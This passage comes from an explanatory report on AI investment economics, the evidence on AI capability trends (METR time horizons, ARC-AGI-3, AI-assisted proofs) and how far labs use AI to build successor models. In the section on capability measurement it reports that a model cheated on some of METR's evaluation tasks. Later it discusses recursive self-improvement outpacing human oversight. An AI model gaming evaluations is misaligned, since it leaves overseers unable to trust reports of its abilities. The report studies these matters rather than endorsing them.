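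### How much revenue the equipment needs

A simplified example helps to show what AI would have to earn. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gave at least $650 billion as the big technology companies' expected AI spending for the year. The companies have since raised their plans, but the figure will do for an illustration. The assumptions are:

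- Companies buy $650 billion of equipment at once, all of it for AI.
- The equipment lasts five years and is then worthless.
- Investors require 10% a year on the purchase price.
- Out of each dollar that customers pay for AI, 50 cents are left for the equipment after electricity, staff, research and all other running costs.

The buyers must recover the purchase price over five years and earn their return on top:

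$650 billion / 5 + 10% × $650 billion = $130 billion + $65 billion = $195 billion a year

This calculation is a little too strict, because it charges the full 10% even after the buyers have recovered part of their money. If they paid interest only on the remaining balance, as with a mortgage, they would need $171 billion. At a 50% margin, the simpler figure would require customers to spend $390 billion a year on AI, or 3.6 times what OpenAI and Anthropic now sell.

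The result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to forty years. The last row of the table uses that mix for the $650 billion, with a life of twenty years for the data centres.

| Assumed life | Needed each year after running costs | Sales needed at a 50% margin | Multiple of the two labs' current sales |
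|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $282 billion | $563 billion | 5.2 |
| 4 years | $228 billion | $455 billion | 4.2 |
| 5 years | $195 billion | $390 billion | 3.6 |
| 6 years | $173 billion | $347 billion | 3.2 |
| Alphabet's mix | $147 billion | $294 billion | 2.7 |

The relevant lifespan of the equipment is how long it can make money, which may be shorter than the time until it breaks. A chip that still works after six years could be worthless after three if newer chips do the same job with much less electricity. The margin matters just as much. With five-year equipment, the required sales are $279 billion at a margin of 70% and $650 billion at 30%.

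The example is too harsh in some respects. Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, thousands of other firms rent the same data centres, and Meta uses AI to sell advertising. Some of the spending also has nothing to do with AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud division.

In another respect it is far too lenient, because it covers only one year of purchases. If the companies bought $650 billion of equipment every year, by the fifth year they would own five times as much, and it would need to bring in $975 billion a year after running costs, which would require nearly $2 trillion in yearly sales. Amazon has told investors that its cloud division alone could have $1 trillion in yearly revenue in five to ten years, which suggests how much growth the companies have in mind.

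Comparing these sums with actual sales can count the same dollar twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 for Claude, and Anthropic pays $60 of it to a cloud company for compute. The two suppliers report $160 of revenue between them, but the law firm paid only $100, and only that amount should count toward the $390 billion. Adding up commitments causes the same problem. Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, and some of Anthropic's $895 billion may pay for the same capacity.

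Some of the revenue that cloud companies report comes from investors in AI companies rather than from AI customers. Investors covered more than half of what OpenAI spent in the third quarter, so they indirectly supplied much of the money OpenAI pays for cloud computing. Sometimes the investor is also a supplier. When a chip maker invests in an AI company and the AI company uses the money to buy its chips, the chip maker's sales go up even if nobody has bought any AI.

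### Who loses if the sales don't come

Shareholders would lose first. They include many people who never chose to bet on AI, since a fund that tracks the whole US stock market holds a lot of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Others chose to invest in AI directly. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The shares sold at $83, reached $115.10 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second. That left buyers in the offering slightly ahead and anyone who bought at the peak down 23% in a day.

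Lenders have taken on a growing share of the risk. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. These estimates are from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

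Much of the borrowing does not show up as debt in the technology companies' accounts. A separate company borrows the money and builds the data centre, and the technology company signs a long lease or guarantees part of the loan. Wells describes a $29 billion data-centre expansion by Meta in which $26 billion was some form of debt. If demand disappears, either the lenders or the technology company will bear the loss, depending on what the contract guarantees, and outsiders often can't see the contract. The Bank of England puts the largest cloud companies' total debts and commitments of this kind at more than $4 trillion.

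Pension savers are exposed to losses on both the shares and the bonds, because pension funds and insurers hold both. In the bust Wells describes, investors have to sell other assets to cover their losses, which spreads the fall in prices to funds and companies that have little to do with AI.

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to another. The Bank thinks the financing could come under strain if people lower their expectations of future AI revenue. It also expects the industry to need more money in 2027 and to raise it in more kinds of market.

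The Bank was warning about fragility, not predicting a crash, and it also credited AI investment with supporting global growth. In one week in November, shortly before the warning, companies on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, with little damage to other markets. But a bigger fall could force funds that had borrowed heavily to sell government bonds too, which are supposed to be the safe part of the financial system.

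Some electricity customers pay for AI investment even if it succeeds. Data centres used over a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. When a utility builds power plants and lines for them, it can charge the data centres directly or spread the cost over all its customers. If it spreads the cost and the data centres later close, the remaining households have to pay for equipment they don't need. A contract that makes a data centre pay for its own connection, whether or not it uses the power, would move most of that risk back to the investors.

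Consumer prices for memory chips also rose recently, by more than 170% in a year, Wells reports, as AI companies outbid the makers of phones, cars and televisions. The Bank of England suspects that AI borrowing is also pushing up interest rates around the world, which makes loans more expensive for governments, households and other businesses.

### The case that it is a bubble

In a bubble, prices rise beyond what future earnings could justify, and people keep buying because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Several features of the AI boom fit that description. The sales needed to repay the investment are far above current sales, some of the money circulates among the same companies, and the equipment wears out quickly. According to Wells, AI investment also contributes more to US economic growth than investment did in the dot-com boom, which ended in a crash. If several companies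 sell similar models, competition may also force them to keep cutting prices, and none may ever earn back its investment.

The stock market gave sceptics such as Marcus some encouragement this autumn, when Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. However, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) attributes the fall to several causes, including doubts about AI spending, tighter credit, a scandal at Nvidia and election results in which voters backed moratoriums on data centres. Nvidia had just reported strong demand for its chips. AI shares were recovering by 1 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026) and falling again by 4 December (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). These swings only confirm that investors are unsure what AI will earn.

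Defenders' best reply is the growth in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together sold 47% more in the third quarter than in the second. At that rate, they would reach the example's $390 billion a year within about ten months. At 10% a quarter, they would need more than three years, and most of the equipment's life would be over by then. So the argument is largely about how long very fast growth can last, and the latest figures are mixed. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Every further year of purchases also adds to the sales the companies need.

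Another reply is that AI is getting cheaper to provide. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today will cost about 8 cents in a year, so a product that loses money now could soon be profitable. Meta, for example, told investors that its personal AI agent, Muse, takes a lot of compute to run but should become more than ten times as efficient within a year.

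But rivals' costs fall as well. If competition forces prices down as fast as costs, customers must buy 13 times as much AI each year to keep revenue level. Falling prices have not hurt Anthropic much so far. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by more than $5 billion because customers used so much more. The effect on data centre owners also depends on why costs fall. Better algorithms let them get more out of the chips they already have, while better chips make those chips obsolete sooner and move the owners toward the three-year row of the table.

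Defenders also point out that AI can be worth much more to its users than they pay. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would pay $60 if she had to gets $40 of value that doesn't appear in any company's accounts, and people who use a free version pay nothing. This is a good answer to the charge that AI is useless, but it doesn't help investors, who can only collect what customers pay. Price cuts move value from the companies to their users.

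Today's products alone probably can't justify spending at this rate. Many investors are betting on future systems. Some will probably lose a lot of money even if AI as a whole does well, because the companies they fund are competing for the same market and not all of them can win it.

### From bad investments to limits on research

Critics of AI spending sometimes move from "investors may lose their money" to "society gets too little for its resources", and then to "AI research should be limited", but each claim needs its own argument.

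Investors can lose money on something that benefits everyone else. If investors spend $100 on a data centre and get back only $60 from customers, who get $150 worth of use out of it, the investors lose $40, the customers gain $90, and society as a whole is $50 better off. Something like this happened after the dot-com boom, when telecoms investors lost fortunes but the fibre-optic cables they had paid for carried internet traffic cheaply for years. An AI bust would leave less behind, since chips age much faster than cables, though the buildings and power connections would last.

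An AI company could also make a good profit while its neighbours pay more for electricity and everybody pays more for memory chips. To show that society gets too little in return, a critic would have to add up costs like these, along with whatever the same money and people could have done elsewhere, and compare them with the benefits to users. The sum should include scientific talent. Wells cites research which found that young AI researchers were leaving top universities for companies, and that the leading ones then did less original work. Nobody seems to have a reliable total, and one is hard to calculate because AI's effect on productivity is uncertain.

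Even a convincing total would not settle whether to limit research. Investors who expect to lose money can stop investing without a law. If the danger is that their losses will spread to banks and pensions, regulators can require companies to disclose their hidden debts and make banks hold more capital against those debts. If the problem is electricity bills, regulators can make data centres pay for their own power lines. These measures deal with the harm directly and leave researchers free to work on better models.

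A limit on research might not reduce the spending much. Data centres run existing models for customers as well as training new ones, so a company that stopped training would still need many of them, and it would still owe the money it had promised. A pause could also make investors' losses worse if customers are waiting for better models before they buy more.

A company that has promised to spend $895 billion needs its sales to grow for many years, which gives it a strong reason to release new models quickly and play down problems that would delay them. This bears on the case for limits because it is a good reason to distrust the company's own judgment of whether a model is safe. But whether the research should be limited still depends on how dangerous the models are, which financial accounts don't measure.

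## Are current systems a step toward transformative AI?

Most of the money going into AI pays off only if future systems are much more valuable than today's. Defenders of the present pace often say they will be, because today's models are an early stage of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nothing like that has shown up in the productivity figures yet. The claim is about where the technology is heading, and it needs four premises:

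1. AI models have become steadily more capable as developers used more compute and better methods.
2. This will continue.
3. The skills that researchers measure are the ones that transformative work requires.
4. Businesses and governments can put such systems to use fairly quickly.

The evidence gets weaker as one goes down the list.

### How fast capabilities have grown

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's error in predicting text falls predictably as training compute increases. The error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Even small reductions in this error brought large gains in what models could do. Developers also found better methods. The most important recent one is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a training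 program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

The best-known measure of the resulting progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

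chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 40 hours and b = 1 would succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks under 25 minutes.

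The horizon only measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a 40-hour horizon also can't necessarily do any week of office work, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. The people who set the times are new to each project, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

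*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish, called their horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, so the horizon has grown about 17-fold in little more than a year, although METR changed its tasks in between. Progress has sped up, because doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, whereas METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or grown 3.6-fold a year.

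The direction is much more certain than the exact figures. Before the update, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so METR had few tasks hard enough to test strong models. In June, METR could not reliably estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

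Outsiders have also checked the statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. At the present growth rate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

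A different problem is that tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes part of the early growth less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't explain the recent growth, which took place well above 30 minutes.

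### Unfamiliar games and open problems

A model could do well on METR's tasks because its developer trained it on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to make such training less useful. It puts a model into simple, unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model has to experiment to learn how each game works and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026.

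By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100% in November. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while in the adapted one it also keeps its internal reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the adapted score is closer to what a well-designed product could do.

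GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it did not get its score by trying everything. Progress also isn't limited to big companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's yearly contest on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% to 91%. The winning programs are open source and run offline.

Open mathematical problems are an even better test of originality, because nobody can train a model on a proof that doesn't exist. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture is about problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible result. The conjecture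 implies that no fast method can guarantee more, assuming, as nearly all experts do, that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).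 Two organisations that work on Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

So far, people know the hypothesis is true but don't understand why. The proof is 17 million lines of code. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was more than 250,000 pages long, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

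These proofs show that AI models can do more than rearrange what people have already written. They are weaker evidence that models can do other kinds of work. A mathematician can state the goal exactly and use Lean to reject wrong proofs with almost no effort. Few managers, doctors or engineers can specify and check their work so easily. People had also picked both problems long ago, so the models didn't have to decide what was worth proving.

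### Will the rise continue?

A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a working week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a full working year in the summer of 2028. At the slower average rate since 2019, it would get there at the end of 2029. Whether the growth continues therefore matters more than its exact rate.

Progress may slow because spending is unlikely to keep growing this fast. The four biggest spenders have nearly tripled their capital spending in two years. If they tripled it twice more, they would be spending about $6.6 trillion a year by 2030, more than a fifth of the present US economy. Reinforcement learning may also have given progress a temporary boost. Developers first used little of their compute for it, then greatly increased the share, which they can't keep doing once it is a large part of the total. But better algorithms get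 more out of each chip, and AI models now do a growing part of the research that produces those algorithms.

So far, people who relied on the long-run trend have guessed too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though this estimate was very imprecise, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra then called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The latest value is at the top of her January range.

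Yann LeCun, whose doubts about language models go back years, has a mathematical reason to expect them to fail at long tasks. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time. If each fragment has a chance e of containing an error that ruins the answer, then the chance that an answer of n fragments is correct is:

(1 − e)^n

If each fragment of an answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-fragment answer is fully correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-fragment answer almost never is.

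The formula assumes that nobody catches the errors. Suppose instead that each step fails 10% of the time, but a checker spots every failure and the model tries again. Each step then takes about 1.1 attempts on average, and the final answer is correct no matter how long it is. Formal mathematics is close to this, which helps explain how a model could contribute to a 17-million-line proof. Models can also notice some of their own mistakes. LeCun's argument is still a good one for long tasks where errors are hard to spot.

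He also thinks that a system cannot learn enough about the world from text, and that AI needs a world model, which predicts the results of actions. In 2022 he said that even a much later version of GPT would not learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2025 he predicted that in three to five years "nobody in their right mind" would make the current approach the central part of an AI system, and it is too early to know whether he was right.

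Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols and rules, as ordinary computer programs do. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the rules of each game in a compact logical shorthand and used that shorthand to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the system "pretty impressive" and its use of symbolic world models "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But he rejected OpenAI president Greg Brockman's claims that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. He wrote that nobody knew how robust its abilities were, and that he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

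Marcus may be right about the symbols, though he notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works. If he is, that counts against the view that bigger language models are enough by themselves, but not against today's systems being a step toward transformative AI, because companies can add whatever methods work. The robustness problem is more serious.

### Work without an answer key

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In its June tests of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) had already seen the model make poor choices about what to measure and which information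 mattered most on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Epoch AI found a similar gap between benchmark scores and real work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch then gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest index scores. A model can fall short of that demanding standard and still save employees a lot of time.

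*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the trend most directly. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used data from OpenAI and Google on real tasks inside those companies to examine the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, while the companies' data give about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compared the same models, the gap was smaller, but the benchmark estimates were still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks suggest.

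Some of that gap probably comes from the measurements. METR times people who are new to a project. A company's own staff would do the same task faster, so the task would count as shorter. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, perhaps because the data are missing. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the hypothetical model with a 40-hour horizon, that would reduce the 80% figure from 10 hours to 2.5, which is a big drop but still a factor of only 4, compared with 33. Anthropic's models might do better than OpenAI's and Google's, but outsiders can't check, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

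So the benchmarks overstate how much real work AI can do alone, probably by a lot. But AI is also improving at tasks that a computer can't mark. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people grade the finished work, have risen steeply too. AI's judgment seems to be improving later and more slowly than its mathematics and programming. Whether it will catch up is the most important uncertainty about the technology itself.

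### "Cannot do it" and "will adopt it slowly"

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies. They accept that AI may transform the economy, but expect this to take decades. Their argument doesn't depend on models hitting a limit.

People tend to run together several stages of AI progress. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and individuals start using the products. Then organisations, laws and professions change to make good use of them. Progress can be fast at one stage and slow at the next. Even when an AI system's test scores improve, a hospital still needs evidence that the system is safe, someone to take responsibility when it fails, and staff who know when to overrule it.

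The proofs and the ARC-AGI scores are evidence of what models can do, and they seriously weaken the claim that AI could not reason about new problems. But they are hardly evidence of how quickly a hospital or a tax office will change. The survey in which most executives saw no effect on sales per employee is more relevant to that question, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. METR's results didn't surprise Kapoor either, and he welcomed its move toward more open-ended tests.

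Two good replies are that AI can spread faster than electricity did, because it needs no new wiring in the customer's building, and that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, far faster than any electricity company's did. But revenue only shows that customers are buying AI, which they may do long before they reorganise around it.

The other reply is that sufficiently capable AI would remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. A firm has to redesign its work around a tool that does half of a job, but it could hand the whole job to a system that does all of it, as it would to a new employee. New firms could also build around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that are slow to change. The two kinds of doubt are therefore connected. Adoption will be slow if models remain poor at judgment, because people will have to check everything. If their judgment becomes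 good, the remaining delays will come mostly from law, trust and the physical world. Those delays can still be long, since a new drug needs trials in patients however quickly an AI designs it.

| Who | Prediction | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | Text alone won't teach a model that an object moves with the table under it | Models got such questions right within about a year |
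| LeCun, 2025 | In three to five years, nobody sensible will build AI around language models | Leading companies still do; the deadline falls between 2028 and 2030 |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is "hitting a wall" | Capabilities kept rising, though partly through new methods |
| Marcus, September 2026 | Astra will do best on checkable tasks and struggle with open-ended real ones | METR and Epoch AI found this pattern in the leading models in November |
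| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Transformative effects will take decades | Use has spread quickly, but most firms had seen little effect by early 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year | About a working week by November |

Sceptics have a poor record when they named something that AI would not learn, and a much better one when they predicted that it would struggle outside tests with clear answers. People who extrapolated from benchmarks were better at predicting what AI would learn than how well it would do outside such tests.

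### When transformative AI might arrive

The shortest forecasts assume that AI will speed up AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over that research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are several months ahead of that scenario, because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam, however, thinks events are far behind *AI 2027*, which assumed task lengths more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

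Mowshowitz and Cotra disagree with Naam partly because they look at the speed of research inside one company, while Naam looks at how long a task a model can handle reliably. Both views could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by doing a huge number of short tasks under human direction. In that case, the acceleration might continue for a while, then slow when human judgment becomes the bottleneck.

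Even economists who expect AI to have a large effect usually predict far less than most people imagine when they think of superintelligence. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds about 2% a year to productivity, which would still be a huge gain by modern standards.

Superintelligence could also arrive years before the economy changes much. A forecast of 2028 for the technology and one of 2045 for its full economic effects can both be right. Slow adoption would give workers and governments time to adjust, but it would offer less protection against the dangers of the models themselves. The companies that build the models are their fastest adopters, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or regulators.

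## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and find bugs in the next models. If those models do the work better, they can help build still better ones, which then do the same. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is one of the two reasons Amodei gave in September for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that it was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

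Suppose a company releases a much better model every twelve months, and its researchers need six months to learn how each one misbehaves and fix it. If AI cuts the time between releases to four months, the next model arrives before they have finished with the last. AI can also speed up safety research, so the outcome depends largely on whether safety or capabilities research speeds up more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not show which does.

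In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety research, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out, so Anthropic is not using its agents only for capabilities research. Safety research tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so these shares probably understate how much effort goes into safety.

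### From assistant to successor

People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different amounts of automation, which makes their statements look more contradictory than they are. Epoch AI has proposed a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL3, AI collaborates with a person, and at AL4 it leads while a person sets the goal and checks the result. As an example of AL4, when a data pipeline fails overnight, an Anthropic engineer can hand Claude the error report and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and explains what it did.

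Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to the company's own research and development. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude assign the levels. Anthropic admits that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective. That makes the exact figure of 26% unreliable, but it can't easily explain such a large rise in six months.

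Some parts of the process are further along. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" a sibling model, GPT-5.6 Luna, meaning it handled the stage after pretraining. Much of the work at OpenAI still needs human supervision.

Full recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system carrying out every stage of developing a stronger model without human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it already has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher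 a few days.

### What the developers measured

Researchers' use of AI is the easiest thing to measure. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At OpenAI, agents worked fewer hours than humans before June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay.

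None of this measures progress. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full day to OpenAI's count, and Anthropic concedes that eight times the code almost certainly overstates the real gain. OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its compute had grown a lot too, so the agents can't explain all of the increase.

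The more useful measure is whether AI completes the work. On the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months earlier, though another Claude judged the results. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was lower. METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to agree, because developers in it thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down.

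AI does best when someone else has chosen the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Choosing the goal is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge, given the outcomes of the researchers' choices, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion around 42%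 of the time. That is impressive for an AI model, but it does not yet justify letting the model run a research project.

Favaro and Clark reply that AI research depends less on brilliant choices than outsiders imagine. They say most of it consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. This seems right for most day-to-day research, but it is less clear for the few decisions that determine what everyone does for the next six months. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a tiny part of the work researchers give to agents.

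In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in overall progress, the measure that matters most, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), an article on the news site Decrypt, reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment.

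The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find bugs. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

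These accounts conflict less than they seem. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing something newer. AI can also contribute heavily to progress without speeding it up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs ever more research just to maintain its pace, and AI may be supplying that extra research. The run of releases is weak evidence that progress is accelerating, since the four models came in different sizes and speeds.

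METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This is the best outside evidence of acceleration, but it is fairly weak. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it into an overall estimate. Anthropic has not published most of the evidence, to avoid helping rivals, so nobody else can assess it.

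In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that, based on internal results, he strongly expects the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He gives no measurements, but his view deserves some weight because he has seen far more than any outsider and is arguing for caution. Still, saying that progress could continue at its present speed is a weaker claim than saying that it is accelerating.

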